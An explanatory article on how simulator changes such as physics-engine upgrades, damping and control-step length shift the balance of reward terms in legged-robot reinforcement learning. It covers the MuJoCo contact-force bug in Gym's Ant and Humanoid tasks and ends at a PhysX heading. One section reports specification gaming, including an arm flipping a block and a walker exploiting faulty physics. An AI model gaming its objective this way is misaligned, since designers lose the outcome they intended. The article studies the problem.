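# Re-tuning rewards after simulator changes in robot learning, and the risk of specification gaming

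## How robots learn to walk in simulation

A legged robot needs a controller that sends commands to its motors many times a second. Engineers long wrote these controllers by hand from the equations of motion. Over roughly the last decade, many have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements, receives a numerical score for them, and gradually shifts towards those that score well. Most of this learning takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how a modelled robot would move. Engineers use simulators for practical reasons: in a Stanford lecture, *Reinforcement Learning on Legged Robots*, Tan (2023) describes real-world training as slow, unsafe, expensive and dependent on human supervision, and simulation as the opposite. The part of the simulator that computes motion and contact is the physics engine; MuJoCo and PhysX are two common ones. A simulator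 parameter is any setting of the simulated physics or robot, such as mass, friction, motor damping, delay or time-step length.

### The training loop

Training produces a policy, a learned controller that maps what the robot senses to motor commands. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained policies for a four-legged robot called ANYmal, and many later projects have borrowed their set-up. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the body's velocities, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of each joint, its own previous commands, and 108 measurements of the ground around the robot. It outputs a target position for each joint. A simple feedback rule converts each target into a motor torque (a turning force) that pulls the joint towards the target like a spring and damps its speed.

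Practice comes in episodes. The simulated robot starts on a patch of terrain with a commanded speed and heading, and the episode ends when its body hits the ground or when 20 seconds have passed. At each step the software computes a reward, the number that scores what the robot has just done. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the discounted sum of rewards,

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

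where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Rudin and colleagues use 0.99 per step. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8%. So the policy's horizon is short: a stumble in the next second matters a great deal, and slow wear on a gearbox doesn't enter at all unless someone writes a term for it.

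Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once and updated the policy 1,500 times in under 20 minutes on a single graphics card. The simulated walking adds up to about 34 days for one robot.

Then an engineer runs the policy on the physical robot, and usually finds something wrong. The engineer may trace the fault to the simulator and change it, for instance by adding a delay or correcting a mass. Sometimes the change comes from outside: when NVIDIA moved from one simulator, Isaac Gym, to another, Isaac Sim, the maintainers of Robotic Systems Lab's *legged gym*, the code behind the ANYmal work, migrated their training environments to a new framework. After such a change the engineer trains again, and if the new policy walks badly, adjusts the reward. Re-tuning, as the word is used here, means changing the reward after something else in the training set-up has changed. (Fine-tuning is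 a different thing: further training of a policy that already exists.)

Some changes require much more adjustment than others. When Rudin and colleagues added an arm to ANYmal, which raised its weight by about 20%, they retrained with the same reward and got very similar performance. An older ANYmal model needed no adjustment either. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much as ANYmal, they reduced the torque penalties and changed other settings. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk. These examples change the robot rather than the physics engine, but the engineer's work is the same. Each run takes 20 minutes, so one person can try about two dozen versions of a reward in a working day.

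### One reward, term by term

A locomotion reward is typically a weighted sum. Each reward term is one measured quantity, such as speed error or torque, and its reward weight is the number that multiplies it. This is the full reward that Rudin and colleagues published for ANYmal:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r = dt\,\big[\; & 1\,\phi(v^{*}_{xy}-v_{xy}) + 0.5\,\phi(\omega^{*}_{z}-\omega_{z}) - 4\,v_z^{2} - 0.05\,\|\omega_{xy}\|^{2} \\
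& - 0.001\,(\|\ddot q\|^{2}+\|\dot q\|^{2}) - 0.00002\,\|\tau\|^{2} - 0.25\,\|\dot q^{*}\|^{2} \\
& - 0.001\,n_c + 2\textstyle\sum_{f}(t_{air,f}-0.5)\;\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $v$ and $\omega$ are the body's linear and turning velocities, and a star marks a commanded or target value. The joint positions and torques are $q$ and $\tau$, $n_c$ is the number of collisions, $t_{air,f}$ is the time foot $f$ has spent in the air, and $dt$ is the length of a time step. The function $\phi(x)=\exp(-\|x\|^2/0.25)$ equals 1 when the robot matches its command exactly and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

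| Term | Weight | What it is for | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | +1 | moving at the commanded speed | task |
| Turn tracking | +0.5 | turning at the commanded rate | task |
| Vertical velocity | −4 | keeping the body from bouncing | style |
| Roll and pitch velocity | −0.05 | keeping the body from rocking | style |
| Joint motion | −0.001 | avoiding fast, jerky joints | style |
| Action rate | −0.25 | avoiding abrupt changes of joint target | style |
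| Foot air time | +2 | longer steps, less shuffling | style |
| Torque | −0.00002 | limiting effort and load on the motors | protection |
| Collisions | −0.001 | keeping knees and shanks from hitting things | protection |

The weights determine how the reward terms trade off against each other. Suppose a robot is commanded to walk at 1 metre per second. It receives 0.85 of the speed reward at 0.8 metres per second, 0.37 at 0.5, and 0.02 standing still. If each of its twelve joints exerts 20 newton-metres, the torque penalty is about 0.1, and at 40 newton-metres it is about 0.38. A policy therefore does better to slow from 1 to 0.8 metres per second, which reduces the speed reward by 0.15, than to double its torques to hold the speed, which increases the penalty by 0.29.

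The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The torque weight looks negligible, but it multiplies a sum of squares that runs into the thousands. The air-time weight looks large, but in MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*, a version of the same environment for the A1, the air-time term counts only when a foot lands, while the tracking terms count at every time step.

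That version shows how much the weights can change as people copy a reward. The tracking weights are still 1 and 0.5, but the collision weight is 1 instead of the ANYmal paper's 0.001, and a new penalty on joints close to their limits has a weight of 10. Some of the other differences reflect different formulas, so the weights aren't always comparable. Rudin and colleagues write that they lowered the torque weight for the A1, but MushroomRL uses 0.0002 for that robot, ten times the value printed for ANYmal. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) also uses 0.0002 for the A1 and two other Unitree quadrupeds, and has separate lists of weights for two humanoids. A higher torque weight could make sense for a lighter robot, since smaller motors produce smaller torques, but neither the ANYmal paper nor the MushroomRL code gives a reason for its choice.

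The MushroomRL version also raises any negative total reward to zero. The same option is on by default in *legged_robot_config.py*, the settings file of LeggedGym-Ex, another derivative. Without this change, a robot whose penalties outweighed its tracking reward would score higher by falling over at once than by walking badly for 20 seconds. However, the change also gives all steps with negative totals the same score, however bad they are.

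Sorting the reward terms into task, style and protection is useful, and *Tutorial 6*, a guide on the forum of the robot maker Menlo, uses similar groups: task tracking, gait and contact, regularisation and safety. But the categories overlap, because one formula can serve several purposes. Rudin and colleagues penalise torque to make motion smoother and more natural. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) penalises it to reduce energy use, and *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) does so both to reduce energy use and to prevent hardware damage. The 2022 quadruped paper penalises collisions to prevent hardware damage, while *SayTap* (2023), which labels every term in its reward by purpose, penalises them to make motion more natural. SayTap lists its penalties on bouncing and rocking separately, under "Sim-to-Real", because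 they are there to help the policy work on the physical robot.

Labels like SayTap's are valuable because readers can't tell a reward term's purpose from its formula alone. A weighted squared-torque term looks the same whether the engineer wanted a graceful gait or had a motor that overheats. In the second case it is a hardware-specific fix, a reward term or weight that is there because of a property of one robot rather than because of the task. Robotic Systems Lab's legged gym code makes such edits easy because a term is included in the reward sum only if its weight in the settings file is non-zero.

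Engineers need an evaluation metric separate from the training reward, because changing the reward weights changes what the total reward means. Rudin and colleagues count how often the robot crosses a stretch of terrain without its body touching anything, a measure whose meaning stays the same when the weights change.

### The gap between simulator and robot

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the physical robot. Tan lists many causes, including wrong parameters, inaccurate contact models, sensor noise and physical effects missing from the simulator, and singles out delay and motor behaviour as important. Developers often address these individually. Genesis World's *Training a locomotion policy with RL* feeds the controller the previous step's command to reproduce a delay of about 20 milliseconds in a real Unitree Go2. ANYmal's motors drive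 the joints through springs, which are hard to model, so Rudin and colleagues used a neural network to compute the torques. Simulators can also give wrong values for their own state, such as the contact forces that legged gym's maintainers call unreliable on some terrain.

Domain randomisation means training over many randomly drawn simulator parameters, so that the policy tolerates errors in them. The learning algorithm maximises the average score across these draws instead of the score in one simulated world. Rudin and colleagues drew each robot's ground friction from between 0.5 and 1.25, added sensor noise, and pushed the robots every ten seconds. LeggedGym-Ex varies the body's mass by up to a kilogram either way. Tan notes that the policy gives up some performance for robustness. For example, a policy that must cope with ice will also walk cautiously on carpet. Tan adds that someone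 has to choose the ranges with care.

System identification fits the simulator's parameters to measurements from the physical robot. In Tan's example, an engineer finds a motor's damping by spinning the motor up, cutting the power, recording how the speed decays, and fitting the damping coefficient to the curve. Doing this for every parameter means taking the robot apart and designing an experiment for each. The automatic alternative is to run the same policy in simulation and on the robot, measure how far the two motions differ, and search for parameter values that reduce the difference. Tan warns that the parameters can overfit. For example, a fitted delay may partly compensate for an error in the motor model, and the simulation will then be inaccurate when the robot moves in a new way.

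### Specification gaming

A high-scoring policy may still not do what its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It is also commonly called reward hacking.

Some cases exploit a loophole in the reward. In one of the article's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down. The reward omitted part of what stacking means, though the physics was correct. Other cases are simulator exploits, which rely on an error in the physics, as when a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. One way to tell the two apart is to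 ask whether the behavior would still earn its reward in a perfect simulator. Flipping the block would, but the sliding walker would presumably get nowhere.

Krakovna and colleagues trace both kinds to the designer's mistaken assumptions. The designer of the block reward assumed that a high bottom face meant a stacked block. The walker's designer held a false belief about the simulator's physics, probably without ever putting it into words. The researchers note that such assumptions tend to be details nobody thought of. They therefore count the training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification. On that view, an engineer who changes the simulator also changes the specification, even if every reward weight stays the same.

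They also concede that they have no objective way to separate gaming from a welcome surprise. Many behaviors of walking robots fall somewhere between the two. Before Rudin and colleagues tuned their reward weights, their policies often made the robots drag a leg or carry their bodies unreasonably high or low. The robots were following their speed commands, which was mostly what the reward function rewarded, and a person had to watch them to judge that this was not the intended walk.

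## Why the same reward asks for different behaviour in a changed simulator

Krakovna and colleagues hold that the simulator is part of the task specification. If they are right, changing the simulator should change which policy is best, and a little algebra shows why it does.

### The best policy depends on the simulator and the weights together

Let $\theta$ stand for the simulator parameters and $w$ for the reward weights. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return,

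$$J(\pi;\theta,w)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_i w_i\,F_i(\pi;\theta),$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the policy's command, $r_i$ is one reward term, and $F_i$ is the discounted total of that term that the policy collects on average. The average runs over the motions that the simulator produces, which is how $\theta$ gets into the objective even if it appears nowhere in the reward code. The best policy is therefore a function of both, $\pi^*(\theta,w)$. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the same way, with the reward and the dynamics (the rules by which one state leads to the next) as two subscripts on one policy.

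Expected return ranks all policies, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). The right-hand form of the equation describes each policy by one total per reward term, such as speed tracking, squared torque or collisions. The weights are exchange rates between these totals. Editing a weight changes the rates but not a given policy's totals, while editing the simulator does the reverse. Either edit can reorder the policies, so an engineer can often use one to cancel the visible effect of the other.

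The best policy in a changed simulator can be different and still be good. Fu and colleagues worked with a simulated four-legged "ant" whose task was to move forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The intact ant runs sideways, but with a policy trained for the damaged body, the ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs. The gait was completely different, but a reward for moving forwards still described what the researchers wanted. Re-tuning is needed only if the designer would reject the new best policy, or if training fails to find it.

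### Three routes from the simulator to the gait

Changing the simulator can change the value of a reward term even when the robot's motion stays the same. For a Unitree Go2, *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (Arora and Ratha, 2026) uses a collision penalty that counts the body parts whose contact force exceeds 0.1. Two physics engines can compute forces on opposite sides of that threshold for the same light brush against a step, and so produce different counts. If a simulator returned zero for every contact force, the penalty would always be zero.

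Arora and Ratha also state explicitly, as few papers do, that a reward weight depends on simulator settings. They add an output to the policy network that predicts motor torques, and penalise the policy when the prediction is wrong, because they expect smooth and efficient gaits to produce predictable torques. The weight on this penalty is sensitive to the domain randomisation settings, "necessitating retuning under new configurations". They suspect that these settings change how nonlinear the relation between the robot's state and its torques is, but they leave this to future work. They report this sensitivity only for the new penalty and its associated training coefficient, not for the sixteen ordinary terms in their reward.

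Changing the simulator can also change how heavily the reward penalises a motion. If the simulated joints have more damping, the same gait needs more torque. The torque term works exactly as before, and its value is correct, but the gait's penalty has grown relative to those of other gaits. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) reports a likely case with Walker2d, a standard simulated two-legged figure. The reward was forward speed, minus a small penalty on effort, plus a constant. With the default settings the figure sometimes learned to hop, which the researchers tentatively blamed on an overly strong ankle. After they modified the settings, it reliably learned gaits closer to human running. The reward has no term that favours running over hopping, so the simulated body determined which one the figure learned.

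Finally, the best policy may stay good but become harder to learn. With the speed term from Rudin and colleagues' reward and a command of 1 metre per second, a half-trained policy that shuffles along at 0.2 metres per second would earn a speed reward of 0.077, compared with 0.018 for standing still. If shuffling incurs a torque penalty of 0.04 and standing still incurs none, the shuffle scores 0.037 overall, and training pushes the policy towards more movement. But if heavier damping doubles the penalty to 0.08, the shuffle scores −0.003, which is worse than standing still. A proper walk might incur 0.2 in penalties and still score 0.8, but an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps may never reach it.

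Lowering the torque weight at this point fixes a learning problem. But unless the engineer schedules the penalty to rise again later in training, the lower weight also applies to the finished gait, which didn't need it.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) document traps of this kind in *Learning to Locomote*. They varied the survival bonus, a constant reward Walker2d receives for every timestep on which it hasn't fallen. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never stepped forward. With no bonus, it struggled to find a basic gait and tended to fall forwards. The default of 1 did much better than either, even though the researchers excluded the bonus from the scores. They also describe an experiment by Abdolhosseini (2019) that changed the simulated body instead, multiplying its torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Weaker bodies got stuck in poor solutions more often, and below some threshold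 they failed to walk at all. Reda and colleagues caution that these are fairly simple benchmark bodies and that a different learning algorithm may react differently.

Learning can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward, in which case re-tuning the reward addresses the wrong problem. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, changed how often a simulated reaching arm received a new command, while keeping the learning algorithm, PPO, at its standard settings. The arm learned well with a new command every 16 milliseconds, but at 4 milliseconds its return stayed near zero. PPO learns from batches with a fixed number of steps, so each batch covers much less time at the faster rate. Scaling the batch size and related settings prevented the failure.

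Running the old policy in the new simulator is a partial check. If it scores higher there than the newly trained policy, the old gait still earns more reward than the new one, and training did not find it.

### Speed against effort

The effect of a changed cost is easiest to see when the policy controls only one quantity, the forward speed $v$. The simulated joints resist motion with a force $kv$, where $k$ is the damping. Pushing against that force takes power equal to force times speed, or $kv^2$. A reward that balances accuracy against effort is then

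$$-(v-v^*)^2 - w\,k\,v^2,$$

with $v^*$ the commanded speed and $w$ the weight on effort. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives

$$-2(v-v^*)-2wkv=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{v^*}{1+wk}.$$

With $v^*=1$ metre per second and $wk=0.1$, the best speed is 0.91 metres per second. An engineer finds that the real joints are harder to move than the simulated ones and doubles $k$, which lowers the best speed to 0.83. To get the old speed back, the engineer halves $w$, which returns $wk$ to 0.1 and the best speed to 0.91.

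The total reward also returns to its old value, −0.091, so a training log would look the same as before, but the simulated motors now deliver twice the power. This does no harm if $w$ was chosen only to get a sensible speed. If it was chosen to keep the motors cool, however, the protection is now half as strong, and neither the speed nor the reward shows this.

How much the weight has to change depends on the penalty formula. Rudin and colleagues penalise squared torque instead of power. In this example the penalty would be $wk^2v^2$, so doubling the damping would quadruple it at any given speed. The speed would drop from the same 0.91 to 0.71, and the engineer would have to divide the weight by four to restore it.

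Behaviour depends on $w$ and $k$ only through their product. Someone who sees a robot walking at 0.91 metres per second can work out that $wk=0.1$, but can't tell a high weight on effort in a lightly damped simulator from a low weight in a heavily damped one. The halved weight therefore reflects the simulator's damping, but the settings file doesn't record this. If a colleague copies the new weight into the original simulator, the robot walks at 0.95 metres per second instead of 0.91.

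Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, like the one above, by observing the controller that minimises it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the modern version of the problem to him and show that behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward, even if the observer knows the policy and the dynamics perfectly. Observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, provided that it is the same in both. Their proof concerns policies that keep some randomness in their choices. Once the engineer has halved $w$, the reward is no longer the same in both environments, so an observer can learn much less about what either reward was for by comparing the two gaits.

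*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) similarly treats the weights a designer writes down as a proxy for the true objective, chosen for the environment the designer had in mind. On this view, a weight of 0.05 means little unless the reader knows which simulator it was chosen for.

Fu and colleagues show this problem in rewards that an algorithm inferred from demonstrations. In small random problems with 16 states, they learned two versions of the reward under the same dynamics, one that could depend on actions and one that depended only on the state. When they changed the dynamics, a policy trained on the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than random, because that reward encoded the old dynamics. The state-only reward still produced the best possible policy. Walking rewards contain many terms that depend on actions and torques, so hand-tuned weights might have a similar problem, though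 Fu and colleagues tested only inferred rewards.

The one-speed example also makes re-tuning look too easy, because a single weight can undo the change completely. Suppose that damping doubles in the knees but not in the hips, that each joint follows a formula like the one above, and that all joints share one effort weight. Halving that weight returns the knees to 0.91 of their target speed but raises the hips to 0.95. No value of the shared weight restores both. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes the same problem when a designer tunes one reward across several environments, and a change that corrects the behaviour in one breaks it in another. The paper adds that several rewards may all produce the right behaviour in the training environments while only some of them work in new ones.

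### Halving the control step

Nothing about the robot has to change for the balance of a reward to shift. Suppose an engineer moves from 50 commands a second to 100, so that the control step $h$ shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01 seconds. One joint target swings back and forth twice a second with an amplitude of 0.3 radians, and the reward penalises the squared change between successive targets, $(a_t-a_{t-1})^2$. For a sine wave of amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$, the average of this quantity is

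$$2A^2\sin^2(\pi f h).$$

For the same motion, that comes to 0.00283 at the longer step and 0.00071 at the shorter one. The shorter step is half as long, so the target moves about half as far and the square of that distance is about a quarter as large.

Some code multiplies every reward term by the step length, as Rudin and colleagues do, and some adds the terms unscaled. This choice makes no difference here. The table assumes perfect speed tracking, which earns a reward of 1 per step, and a penalty weight of 1.

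| Collected in one second | 0.02 s steps | 0.01 s steps |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking, plain sum | 50 | 100 |
| Action-change penalty, plain sum | 0.141 | 0.071 |
| Speed tracking, times step length | 1 | 1 |
| Action-change penalty, times step length | 0.0028 | 0.0007 |
| Penalty as a share of tracking, either way | 0.28% | 0.07% |

The relative penalty for the same oscillation is now a quarter of what it was. The policy can double the oscillation's amplitude and incur the same relative penalty as before, so an engineer may well see a shakier robot and conclude that the action-rate weight was too low. Multiplying the weight by four is the right correction, and the engineer can calculate that factor rather than find it by trial and error.

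Other terms change by different factors. Arora and Ratha's reward penalises the change between successive targets, the change in that change, and joint acceleration, with each penalty multiplied by the step length. The second penalty would fall about sixteenfold for the oscillation above, while the acceleration penalty would hardly change because its formula divides by the step length before squaring. No single factor would therefore restore all three penalties, even though they all encourage smoothness.

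When Farrahi and Mahmood shortened the reaching arm's simulated time step from 16.5 to 2 milliseconds, they rescaled some reward components to keep the relative weighting close to the original. They also warn against changing the physics engine's own step just to get a different control rate, since the simulated world may respond differently to the same commands. They kept the physics step at 2 milliseconds and held each command for several steps.

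The discount factor is also applied per step. If it stays at 0.99 when the simulator goes from 50 to 100 steps a second, a reward one second away keeps 37% of its value instead of 61%. The horizon over which rewards matter, usually measured as $1/(1-\gamma)$, is still 100 steps, but that is now 1 second instead of 2. A gait that sacrifices a little speed now to avoid a stumble 1.5 seconds later therefore loses part of its advantage, even though the reward weights are unchanged.

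One can avoid this by defining the discount per second. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) does this so that the return keeps a stable meaning as steps shrink. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a discount of 0.25 per second, which is about 0.95 per 40-millisecond step. For the walking robot, the conversion gives $0.99^{0.5}\approx 0.995$ per step at the faster rate. But Farrahi and Mahmood found that this conversion hurt learning at steps shorter than the one they had tuned for, possibly because it made the algorithm's estimates noisier, so they converted the discount only for longer steps. An engineer may therefore have to choose between the right objective and one that the algorithm can learn from.

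### A reward landscape measured on a hopping robot

These effects are hard to separate in a real project, because the engineer sees only the policies that training happens to find. *Shaping in Practice* (2017) avoided the problem by measuring the reward directly. Its robot was a single leg with a rolling foot, mounted on a boom, that had to hop fast. The paper mapped the robot's reward landscape by trying out controllers on the physical leg. Each point in the landscape represents one way of controlling the leg, and the height at that point is the reward it earns.

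Large parts of such a landscape are flat because failed attempts generally earn no reward. A learning algorithm that starts in a flat region can't tell which changes would increase the reward, and its failures can also damage the robot. The researchers then mechanically changed the leg's effective weight but kept the same reward signal, and the landscape changed as a result.

Since the measurements came from a physical robot, errors in simulated physics can't explain the difference. A policy trained on a simulated robot of the wrong weight has, in effect, learned on a different reward landscape from the real robot's.

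The researchers consider the effect useful and propose "training wheels", temporary mechanical changes that make a robot easier to train. A summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems contrasts this with the usual practice of adjusting the reward signal, and reports more reliable learning with less initial tuning. But the study covers only one hopping leg, so an engineer can't use it to predict how far the landscape of a walking robot would shift. It also gives no reason to re-tune the reward, since fast hopping was still the goal after the weight changed.

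### Changes that need no re-tuning

If a change leaves the order of the policies intact, the best policy stays best. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant preserves the order, for example when a new version of the code multiplies every term by the step length, although some learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of the reward. Potential-based shaping, which adds hints to a reward in a particular way, also preserves the best policies under any dynamics. Skalse and colleagues describe other changes to a reward that are harmless only under particular dynamics, so these could become harmful when the simulator changes.

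Cao and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the policy, but they study a process that runs forever. In walking simulations, a fall usually ends the episode, so a positive constant becomes a survival bonus, with the effects that Reda and colleagues found.

Small changes are usually safe, and a result known as the simulation lemma gives a limit on the harm they can do. In the form given by *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), the same policy's value in two environments differs by at most

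$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_R$ limits the difference in reward at each step and $\epsilon_T$ the difference in the probabilities of the next state. Suppose the return of every policy moves by at most $\epsilon$. A good gait that led every bad one by more than $2\epsilon$ is then still ahead, since it can lose at most $\epsilon$ and a rival can gain at most $\epsilon$.

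For walking robots, though, the formula guarantees little in practice. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can score more than 100, yet an $\epsilon_T$ of only 0.01 allows a difference of about 50. The 2024 paper criticises the classical bound for this kind of overestimate. In a simulator without randomness, even a one-gram change in mass always leads to a slightly different next state. The formula counts this as the largest possible change in the dynamics, however similar the two states are.

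In practice, the effect of a change depends on how far the best gait outscores the others. If two gaits score nearly the same, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. Cao and colleagues point out that optimal actions typically don't vary smoothly with the reward, the discount or the dynamics. Walker2d, which sometimes hopped and sometimes didn't under identical settings, may have been close to such a tie. Even a large change can be harmless when the good gait scores far higher than the alternatives, which would explain why Rudin and colleagues could add an arm to ANYmal and keep the reward.

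Sometimes even the policy can stay the same. In *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity* (2021), a legged robot learned to turn itself in flight by swinging weighted feet. The researchers trained one policy on foot weights between 230 and 430 grams. It worked well beyond that range and nearly matched policies trained only on the correct weight, so they concluded that retraining was unnecessary.

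## Simulator changes that altered rewards in practice

Engineers usually change several things in a simulator at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards what happened to the reward. An upgrade of the MuJoCo physics engine is easier to follow than most cases. It set part of a reward to zero, although nobody had edited the reward's formula.

### Contact forces that read as zero

The upgrade affected two walking tasks, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid. Both belong to Gym (now Gymnasium), a collection of practice tasks on which researchers compare learning algorithms. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used its MuJoCo tasks. With the default weights in the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the documentation page for that task, a healthy ant receives

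$$r = 1 + v_x - 0.5\,\|a\|^2 - 0.0005\,\|F\|^2$$

at each step. Here $v_x$ is forward speed, $a$ is the vector of motor commands, and $F$ collects the contact forces and torques on every body part, with each number limited to between −1 and 1. The constant 1 is the healthy reward, a survival bonus. Humanoid's reward has the same four parts with different weights.

Starting with MuJoCo 2.0, released on 1 October 2018, the engine filled in the array of contact forces only if the robot's model contained a force-related sensor. Ant and Humanoid evidently had no such sensor, so their code read an array of zeros. The simulated ground still supported the robots' feet, and the program raised no error because zeros are valid values.

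In an early GitHub report, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, the user pratikac noted that the last 84 of Ant's 111 observations were always zero, which was odd for a robot standing on the ground. Others found the same problem in Humanoid and pointed out that the rewards of both tasks had changed too. The simulator upgrade had zeroed these observations and removed a penalty from the rewards, although the penalty's weight remained in the code.

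The maintainers agreed that this was a bug, but chose to require the older MuJoCo rather than fix the tasks for version 2.0. One of them said the tasks didn't really work with 2.0 anyway. A user then asked whether anyone could trust published results from the affected set-up. Another user, tarod13, replied that comparisons between methods on the same version were as valid as any, but that comparisons across versions were pointless. The first user still worried that one algorithm might beat another under 2.0 and lose to it under 1.5.

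A second report, *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, drew less interest, and a maintainer closed it in favour of an older discussion. A user called anyboby objected that contact forces were part of the reward and should stay the same across versions. For identical states, anyboby's replacement code produced the same rewards as the older engine. This was a good check of the repair because it compared the rewards directly, without training a policy.

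Some researchers stayed on the old version. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) warned readers about the zeros and used MuJoCo 1.5, as did *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). New users were still running into the problem in February 2022. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, JamesKCS (2022) ran Ant for 10 million steps with random commands and never saw a non-zero contact value. The installation instructions by then told users to install MuJoCo 2.1.0, which produced the fault. Switching to MuJoCo 1.5 restored the values.

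The missing penalty probably didn't matter much for Ant. Ant has 13 moving body parts with six force and torque values each, so $\|F\|^2$ can't exceed 78 and the penalty can't exceed 0.039 per step, compared with a survival bonus of 1. Losing the observations may well have affected learning more than losing the penalty.

How much the penalty on impact forces mattered in Humanoid depends on where a cap of 10 is applied, which the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* describes in two incompatible ways. Its formula caps the squared forces before multiplying them by the weight of 0.0000005, which would mean the penalty was always negligible. Its table of settings caps the finished penalty, which would let a hard impact reduce the reward by up to 10, twice the survival bonus of 5.

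A contact penalty that is always zero would be more serious in a reward meant for hardware. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design* includes a penalty on foot forces above about 350 newtons, partly to protect the company's Asimov humanoid from impacts. If the simulator returned zeros for those forces, a policy could stomp without being penalized, and the training log would show no violations.

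### What versions 4 and 5 changed

Gym's maintainers added version 4 of the tasks in 2022, using a newer interface to MuJoCo. Version 4 could report contact forces in Ant again, but only if the user switched them on. In Humanoid, the contact penalty stayed at zero because of another bug. Version 5 restored both penalties. The Farama Foundation announced it on 4 October 2024, six years after the release of MuJoCo 2.0.

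| Task version | Ant's contact observations | Ant's contact penalty | Humanoid's contact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, with MuJoCo 1.5 | 84 values | active | active |
| 2 and 3, with MuJoCo 2.0 | 84 zeros | always zero | always zero |
| 4 | off by default | off by default | always zero |
| 5 | 78 values | active | active |

The version 4 default for Ant was based on a faulty experiment. The maintainers had compared training with and without contact forces, seen lower scores with them, and blamed the extra observations. But turning on the observations also turned on the penalty, so the two sets of runs had different rewards. An ant that moved identically in both could score up to 39 points less over a 1,000-step episode with the penalty on. In December 2022 one maintainer, rodrigodelazcano, conceded that the original justification was wrong and offered to rerun the experiments, according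 to Lightrun's copy of the bug report, *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*.

A separate evaluation metric, such as the distance the ant walked, would have allowed a fair comparison.

Version 5 also fixed the healthy reward, which the tasks had given at every step, even when the robot was unhealthy (for Humanoid, when its torso is too high or too low). By default, an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the error added at most one extra reward per episode. The Farama Foundation reports that the fix speeds up learning.

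Another correction, made in version 5, raised the friction of one model's right foot from 0.9 to 1.9 to match the left. The change doesn't appear in the version histories for Ant or Humanoid, so the model was most likely Walker2d. Walker2d's reward has no term for symmetry, so a policy trained on the uneven feet could benefit from pushing off harder with the left one. A designer who disliked the resulting limp might have added a symmetry penalty, even though the cause was the right foot's friction value.

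Some fixes affected only the logs. The entry for Ant's control penalty had sometimes contained its contact penalty instead, and the foundation also corrected a control entry that left out the reward weight. An engineer using the uncorrected logs to decide which weight to change could easily adjust the wrong one.

The only measured effect in the announcement is that training runs 5 to 7% faster, because version 5 drops observations that were always zero. These include six of Ant's 84 contact values, which belonged to the fixed world and not to the robot. The announcement refers readers to separate discussions for the effects of the contact and healthy-reward fixes. Without those measurements, it is unclear how much the reward changes affected the gaits.

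Other changes also make old and new scores hard to compare. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo*, scores from versions 2 and 3 are comparable with version 4 for most tasks but not for Ant or Humanoid, while version 5 differs from version 4 in most tasks. Gym release 0.21.0 also changed Humanoid's body slightly without giving the task a new version number, so two papers that name "Humanoid-v3" may have used different robots. The oldest versions remain available for reproducing past work, but they moved to a separate package on 27 June 2025, according to the foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

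### Contact reports in PhysX

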